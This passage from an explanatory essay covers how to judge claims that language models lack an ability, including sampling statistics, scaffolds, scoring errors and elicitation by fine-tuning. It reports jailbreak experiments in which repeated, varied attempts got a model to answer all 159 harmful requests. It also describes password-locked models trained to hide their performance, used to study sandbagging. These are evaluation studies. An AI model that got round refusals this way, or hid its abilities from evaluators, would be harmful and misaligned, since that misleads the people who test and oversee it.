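By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber exercises at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, but the oldest was making little progress while the newest had already completed most of the steps.

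How runs end helps explain a plateau. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up their budget, so a larger one might have added successes. On the other four benchmarks in the main experiment, fewer than 8% did so in either condition. Most unsuccessful runs there ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended this way, long before reaching 10 million tokens. The flat curve is good evidence that letting the model continue did not help under this scaffold, but it doesn't show what 10 million tokens of useful work, such as consulting medical literature, would have achieved.

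A curve that is flat at zero is especially easy to misread because it counts as a plateau even if a larger budget would lead to success. A curve for completing The Last Ones would have been flat at zero up to 30 million tokens. Partial credit can reveal progress sooner. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a model that completes more of them with each increase in budget has probably not reached its limit.

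### When longer runs do harm

Extra tokens can also reduce accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, as evidence, and in their own HealthBench runs some models abandoned good answers as they continued. If an evaluator scores only the final answer, an excessive budget can make a model look unable to do something it did correctly earlier in the run.

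The curve S(t) can't show harm from longer runs, because a run keeps any credit it has earned and so the curve never falls. To detect that harm, an evaluator has to score the answer the model would have given at each budget.

A larger token budget seems to help much more when the model can tell good work from bad. AISI found the largest benefits where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, and suspects that the benefits are weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success rises beyond some point, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless approach.

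### The unit-distance problem

A model can also produce a successful proof that it often fails to find. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture about the planar unit-distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

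OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (2026) reported from the resulting chart that the internal model succeeded only half the time even with the largest token budget. A single run at that budget would therefore have had an even chance of failing and wrongly suggesting that the model couldn't solve the problem. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model could solve it should have lowered that estimate only to 33% after one such failure.

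OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and made these measurements on one it had solved, so there was already a proof to compare them with. For an unsolved problem, an evaluator sees only failures and can't tell whether the model succeeds half the time, once in a thousand runs or never. A different prompt may also change the result. Understanding AI reported that the mathematician Xiao Ma used a small hint to get GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to disprove the conjecture.

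### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

A model's training may determine where its curve flattens. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, found that models trained to use extra inference compute helped on every task it studied. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether such models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they did during training.

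Suppose developers train a model on tasks for which it writes at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Depending on the training method, its answers may stop improving at about that length or keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did not extrapolate, and that developers began to learn how to achieve it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. AISI and Irregular's observation that newer models started to benefit from much larger budgets fits this account but does not establish it.

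Because a few unusually long training tasks would distort a simple maximum, Tillman defines the training limit N as the compute per task below which 99% of the total training compute falls. Two quantities then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If it stops at 2 million tokens and N is equivalent to 100,000, the ceiling is 20. The slope, p, compares actual performance at a larger amount of compute C with a curve f fitted to the results below N:

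performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose the model scores 40% at N and the fitted curve predicts 50% at ten times N. If it scores 45%, p is 0.5, because the model improved half as much as predicted. A slope of zero means the extra compute had no effect.

The distinction affects what evaluators can infer from small tests. If a model does not extrapolate, a test that reaches N may show most of what longer reasoning can achieve, although other tools or scaffolds could still help. If it does extrapolate, its performance at N may be far below what a well-funded user could get. Tillman notes that outsiders usually do not know how much compute a model used per task in training. They can see that a curve has flattened at 5 million tokens, but not whether that is 50 times the training limit or still below it.

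## How many attempts a claim allows

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt with the same prompt and budget. Allowing more attempts can therefore make a true claim of inability false.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. With one attempt, this is the ordinary success rate, p. Attempts are independent if the outcome of one has no effect on the others. All k then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

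pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. Someone who can retry and recognise a right answer needs a high pass@k, while someone who must rely on the model every time needs a high p^k. The table compares the two measures for ten attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically 0% |
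| 10% | 65% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a sample of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and judged each attempt with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the output.

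Putting the observed success rate into the formula above gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the correct ones, c. Their unbiased estimator is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simple formula would give 67%.

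For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to estimate pass@k for each problem and then average the estimates. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. Treating 50% as the rate for both problems would give a pass@10 of 99.9%, when the correct figure is 50%.

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. For a smaller version of the model, the best sampling temperature rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who allows 100 attempts but keeps the temperature that was best for one may understate what the model can do.

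### What a run of failures proves

If every attempt fails, the estimator gives a pass@k of zero, but the true success rate may be higher. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The exact 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures is close to 3/n when n is more than about 20.

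| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 50%. After 25 failures the rate could still be 11%, and at that rate the model would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 99.7% of the time. A test with 25 attempts therefore can't support a claim that the model will fail for users who make 50. To show with 95% confidence that pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is below 10%, an evaluator needs about 28 failures for every attempt the claim allows, or more than 2,800 for a claim about 100 attempts.

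In the invented test of 20 program repairs, the model tried each task once and failed every time. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider class, the upper bound on the model's average success rate for that class is about 14%. For any one task, though, the single failure only puts the upper bound on its success rate at 95%.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Repeated runs at temperature 0 may be nearly identical, in which case 25 failures give little more evidence than one. A broken tool can make every attempt fail for the same reason. Resubmissions within one run aren't independent either, because the model's earlier answers are in its context.

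*The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on language models that can write tokens in any order, says that consistent failure "despite a vast sampling budget" suggests a problem is beyond a model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary". Such failure is good evidence that success is rare under that setup, but not that it is impossible.

### What thousands of attempts can reveal

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage rose steadily with the number of attempts for almost every combination of model and task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

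Some models would have looked incapable in an ordinary test. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family, which was trained on less code, solved any of those problems in 10,000 attempts. That puts the upper bound on a Pythia model's success rate at 0.03% for any one problem.

Long runs of failures can also expose faults in a test. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at just one of 128 school mathematics problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong.

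Average coverage rises much more slowly than the formula for a single problem might suggest. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Yet across a whole benchmark, coverage often follows a power law:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve that share.

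Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. But success rates vary widely between problems, and the few with extremely low rates remain unsolved after many attempts. They showed that a power law appears when the distribution of success rates follows a particular pattern near zero. By fitting a curve to the whole distribution, they could also predict the benefit of more attempts from far fewer samples. This helps an evaluator estimate how many problems have success rates too low to measure directly, but it doesn't identify which of those problems are impossible for the model.

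Newer experiments show the same rise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The model solved 7.4% of the problems with one attempt and 53.3% with 256. Lucky guesses may account for part of the rise, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed at random would find 23% of the answers in 256 attempts.

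### Picking out the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, but many tasks have no automatic checker. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried selecting one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. The accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

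A model may therefore be able to solve a problem even though a user can't get the solution from it. The user might have 10,000 answers, including the right one, but no practical way to identify it.

An imperfect checker can accept wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that pass a benchmark's unit tests but fail a more thorough set. If 10% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, one in three accepted programs is wrong. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't change that proportion. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false successes, and that some could not match one attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts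 was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

Checkers can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites for 122 competitive programming problems on solutions that the dataset listed as correct. For 35 of the problems, at least one of those solutions failed. If every attempt at such a problem fails, the checker may have rejected correct solutions.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

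Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They compared base models with the same models after RLVR. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that weren't used in training.

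| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate with one attempt, but the base model did better with 256 attempts, and its lead grew as training continued. Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in programming and visual reasoning, and concluded that the trained models' abilities were bounded by those of their base models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems in repeated sampling, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23.

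An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves each problem in 1% of attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% on half of the problems and cuts it to 0.01% on the other half. pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. Whether the trained model has lost the ability to solve the second half depends on how many attempts it gets, since with 30,000 attempts per problem it would solve about 95% of them.

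The crossover did not always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three produced a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. On an easier test, all six did. Their evidence better supports the claim that training adds little at large k than the claim that it always narrows what a model can do.

Some correct answers could also have been lucky guesses, since random guessing would find about 64% of AIME answers in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for that test. They therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Of the six they could judge, the base model had produced sound reasoning for five, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, because a guess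 is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It concluded from this measure that RLVR does promote correct reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a success.

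*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views, based on how errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, the model completes the solution 12% of the time. Training can therefore make a practically unreachable solution routine by improving only steps that the model could already do.

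Chen, Zheng and colleagues questioned what a falling pass@256 means. Training typically makes about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's outputs less varied, which can reduce success on other problems. The team tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. The total still fell, because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

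Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. These experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and one training set. It is also somewhat uncertain which problems were newly solvable, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%.

Theory has not settled the matter. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as choosing at random from a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training changes only how often the model picks each strategy. If each strategy can solve at least one problem that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem, because using one strategy more often means using another less. If it is also true that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest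 problems, the base model must overtake the trained one in pass@k at large k.

The proof shows how a crossover can arise, but its assumptions rule out the improvement of individual steps that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes. Liu also shows that if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can raise pass@1 without lowering pass@k at larger k. Whether RLVR can add abilities therefore depends on whether real training only reweights strategies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR mostly does reweight them when the model gets no outside help in finding new solutions.

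Results may differ for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which a model could use tools. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result for mathematics without tools. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training with several rounds of interaction might overcome the limits they found. They also reported that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised performance above the base model's at every number of attempts tested.

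With only one attempt, models can clearly do more after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The claim that RLVR adds nothing new is about large k, where k is the number of attempts, and whether it holds seems to depend on the training method and the task.

### Where retries stop counting as ability

With unlimited attempts, almost every inability claim is false. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually solve everything, as the random program UNIFORM would. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows mathematically that, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with a nonzero success rate. It proposes reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ, which could be set to 1%, 50% or 95%.

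Retries can also make a weak system look like an advance. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The paper compares three elaborate coding agents with simple strategies, including one that called GPT-4 up to five times and raised the temperature each time. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one agent cost more than 50 times as much. The paper concludes that evaluations must control for cost, because accuracy can rise through "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying".

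They object to treating a higher score as evidence of a better design. A solution found on the thousandth attempt can still be valuable. If a proof checker accepts it, the proof is as good as one found on the first attempt, provided the search was feasible with the resources available.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn this into a number:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

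If attempts are independent, the cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one correct answer. At $0.10 per attempt, it is $10 for a success rate of 1% and $100,000 for a rate of one in a million. Erol and colleagues compare this figure with the cost of hiring a qualified expert. The comparison suggests a more precise inability claim, that the model can't do the task for less than a person would charge. Such a claim can soon go out of date, since the lowest cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

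The cost-of-pass is infinite if the success rate is zero, but a test with no successes doesn't establish a rate of zero. After 25 failures at $1 each, the 95% bound implies only that a success costs at least about $9 on average. In general, a long run of failures shows that the expected cost of a success is more than about a third of the amount spent on the attempts.

An average success rate can make retries look cheaper than they are. If a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average success rate is 46%. At $1 per attempt, that suggests a cost of $2.17 per success. But retrying every task until the model solves it costs about $26 per task, because most of the failures are on the harder half. After one failure, a second attempt at the same task has only a 10% chance of success. *The Retry Tax* (2026), which analyses repeated attempts by software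 and customer-service agents, also warns that retrying the same task can raise the cost per completed task.

The calculation should also include the cost of checking answers. If each attempt costs $0.10 and checking it takes $5 worth of a person's time, a 1% success rate means about $510 per correct answer instead of $10. METR recommends counting all such costs, and adds that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. A model that needs 50 attempts to succeed may be useful for finding a proof but useless for making irreversible payments.

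For safety claims, the relevant number of attempts is often the number an attacker can make. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed experiments in which researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests, varying the request each time. Meta's Llama 3 8B eventually complied with all 159 requests. A test with a single attempt per request would have recorded many of those requests as safely refused.

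## Prompts, answer formats and extra training

More attempts help little if the same problem affects every one. A model may fail a thousand times in a row because the prompt discourages reasoning, the scoring program can't read its answers, or a filter blocks the question.

### One added sentence

In early 2022, even the largest language models did badly on problems that took several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompts. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model.

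| Test | Direct answer | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Anyone who saw only the direct answers would have concluded that the model couldn't join the last letters of four words. Eight worked examples with written reasoning improved arithmetic more than the added sentence did, raising the MultiArith score to 93.0%, but reasoning didn't help with everyday knowledge.

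One of the apparent gains came from the answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% and reasoned answers 54.8%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably couldn't use many of the direct answers. When Kojima and colleagues prompted for the answer with "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3% and reasoned answers 52.3%.

*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) examined a larger set of failures, 23 tasks on which no previously tested model had beaten the average human rater. The earlier tests of these tasks, now known as BIG-Bench Hard, had used prompts with example answers but no reasoning. When the examples included worked reasoning, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

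### When models reason by default

Many models now reason without being asked, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Evaluators are therefore much less likely to miss an ability because they forgot to ask for reasoning, but it is now harder to find out what a model can do without reasoning.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either asked for the final answer without any working, or wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model at most 16 tokens later. Many models ignored the request. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", 29 open-weight models gave long answers a third of the time.

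The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over the answers that the researchers cut short. The first figure understates how much the model relied on written reasoning, because 79% of its supposedly direct answers contained some, or were at least long.

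The choice also reversed which model gained more from a chain of thought in about one pair in five. For school mathematics, it changed the average effect of putting five solved examples in the prompt from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 2.9. The examples contained answers without working, and they nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted. An evaluator who adds such examples to help a model may therefore suppress reasoning that would have helped it more.

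Neither method isolates the effect of reasoning perfectly, because starting a model's reply for it can also disturb the answer. Anyone who claims that a model can't solve a problem "without reasoning" has to specify how the evaluator prevented it from reasoning.

Limiting a model's reasoning may keep it from answering at all. *ManagerBench* (2025) tested models on choices between two options, A and B. A version of Google's Gemini with limited reasoning failed to give either answer 44.51% of the time, compared with 0.20% without the limit. The limit probably caused most of these failures, and they provide little evidence of which option the model would have chosen.

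Changing the prompt or the reasoning effort does not always improve a model's score. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), recent models ranked the sentences of a web page by how likely readers were to highlight them. None beat the best earlier model by the margin set in advance. High reasoning effort scored no better than low, and a prompt tailored to the task didn't help either. Failures that persist after such changes are better evidence of a real limit than a single low score, at least for the settings tried.

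### Wording and sampling settings

Jo and Wilson's experiments, described earlier, found that rewording a question could move a model's accuracy by several points in either direction. On some tests, though, the prompt makes almost no difference to strong models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models scored 97–99% on the American law school admission test whether they were given no added prompt, an instruction to act as an expert or a restricted answer format. On a set of 1,037 questions, all differences between prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were within 2 points. A better prompt could hardly have raised such high scores, but a bad one could have lowered them a lot, and none did. For smaller models, the results were too variable to rule out larger effects.

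An instruction to reason can still lower a model's score. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning. At one difficulty level, such an instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, part of the harm came from formatting. The test required answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data, and 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often when they reasoned first. For Mistral-7B, the share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A likely reason is that the reasoning used up tokens the model needed for the answer.

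Sampling settings can have similar effects. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics contests, changing one condition at a time (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025).

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which fixes the chance draws | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
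| top_p, which excludes unlikely tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Computer hardware | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Usually 1 to 2 points |

Cutting the output limit also lowered scores, and so did leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made results less stable. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best settings for each model separately and averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

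These effects are large partly because the tests are short. One of the contests has 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points. Chance differences of this size can also make a useless change look like progress. The OpenRS developers had reported that extra training raised their models' scores by 10–15 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the original model.

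Evaluators can no longer adjust all of these settings on every model. According to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set a temperature or top_p, so the study used the provider's defaults. A claim about such a model covers only the sampling settings its developer allows.

### Answers lost in scoring

A scoring program usually looks for the answer in a particular place or form. If it doesn't find the answer there, the evaluator may record a failure even when the model solved the problem.

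Parsing failures affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a pattern-matching program could not extract an answer from a model's reply. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the program failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and almost none from the larger EuroLLM models. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the small model knew almost no science. Larger models don't always give more readable answers, though. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the program failed on 21.2% of replies from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model but only 4.9% from the 8-billion-parameter version.

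Exact matching creates a similar problem. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, initially rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb", and rejected a range of numbers because the model had used a longer dash. Its developers then turned some items into multiple-choice questions. The share of models answering one of them correctly rose from 0% to 96%. The models may have been giving the right answer in different words, or the list of options may have made the question easier. Only 11 of 28 models answered another converted item correctly, so the new format did not always give the answer away.

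Some scoring programs guess when they can't read a reply, which can raise or lower a score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reanalysed stored replies to PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. The guessing rule added 9.7 points to the score of one model, Pixtral. The same program also overrode answers it had read correctly. For a Llama model, this turned right answers into wrong ones on 153 of 600 questions. A program that never guesses gives no credit for its own guesses, but it may still miss correct answers.

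For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. On one problem, the answer key gave a rope's tension as √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the scoring program gave no credit. On the three benchmarks based on public exercises, the physicists examined 152 cases in which the model had seemingly failed every attempt. They attributed four to the model and the other 148 to faulty scoring, wrong answer keys or badly posed questions.

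After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench, one of the public-source sets, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the PHYBench gain came from crediting answers that the old program had rejected, since the number of questions fell only from 100 to 87. On Humanity's Last Exam, the percentage rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model's score there was equivalent to about 96 correct answers before and 91 after. If the removed questions were faulty, the higher figure is fairer. But for four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so they couldn't find wrong answers that had earned credit.

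### Refusals counted as failures

A model may also fail because its developer has stopped it from answering. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers detected the queries, which then went to a less capable model. Anthropic blocked them because it thought the model's biological abilities could be dangerous, so a low biology score would have been closer to evidence of those abilities than evidence against them.

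According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, evaluators could count a blocked task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, let the older model answer, and about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to that model. The resulting score measures what a customer would get, but not what either model can do alone.

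Refusals can also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark, the next version of the model refused 49.3% of the time with one scaffold and 16.8% with another. If refusals count as failures, the highest possible scores are 50.7% and 83.2%. Claude Opus 5 generally refused more often with the second scaffold than with the first.

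*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals as failures because a model could otherwise raise its score by skipping difficult items. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model gives correct answers. For a claim about ability, it is more informative to record refusals, technical errors and unreadable answers separately, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* does for refusals. Readers can then calculate the score with or without counting them as failures.

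### Skills the test was not meant to measure

Psychologists have long faced a related problem with children, who may fail a reasoning test because they don't understand the question or can't remember the instructions. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands also hide the abilities of language models, and whether the effect is larger in weaker models.

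Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of grammar. One is to ask the model which of two sentences is more grammatical, which also requires it to understand the question and answer with a number. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, which requires no question. Hu and Frank made the same comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with using its probabilities to choose between given answers.

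They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The simpler method generally gave better results, though its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. Its advantage also shrank as a single model was trained, so the simpler method revealed abilities earlier. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when asked directly about grammar, but they did better when judged by whether they gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

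The pattern had exceptions. The Pythia models showed little change with size on several tests, and the overall trend was not statistically significant for one kind of reasoning problem. Choosing an answer is also not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing between them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

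Task demands exaggerate differences between models. Suppose a weak model can solve 60% of the problems in a test and a strong one 90%, but the test also requires a strict answer format, which the weak model gets right 30% of the time and the strong one 95%. If the two skills are independent, the weak model scores 18% and the strong one about 86%. The strong model can solve one and a half times as many problems, but its score is almost five times as high.

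An extra demand is sometimes legitimate. If a program passes a model's output to other software that needs valid JSON, a model that can't produce valid JSON is unsuitable for the job. But it is a mistake to report that result as an inability to reason.

### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

A model that fails with every prompt evaluators try may still succeed with a prompt they haven't tried. Without finding that prompt, evaluators can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a particular task. To learn how well fine-tuning works for this purpose, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

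In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining coding mistakes and answering multiple-choice questions.

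For tasks with long answers, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the researchers used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often did far worse than they could with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not eliminate the difference. This matters when a model may be better than anyone available to teach it. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a safety evaluation of Claude 3 that relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and argue that this weakens its conclusions.

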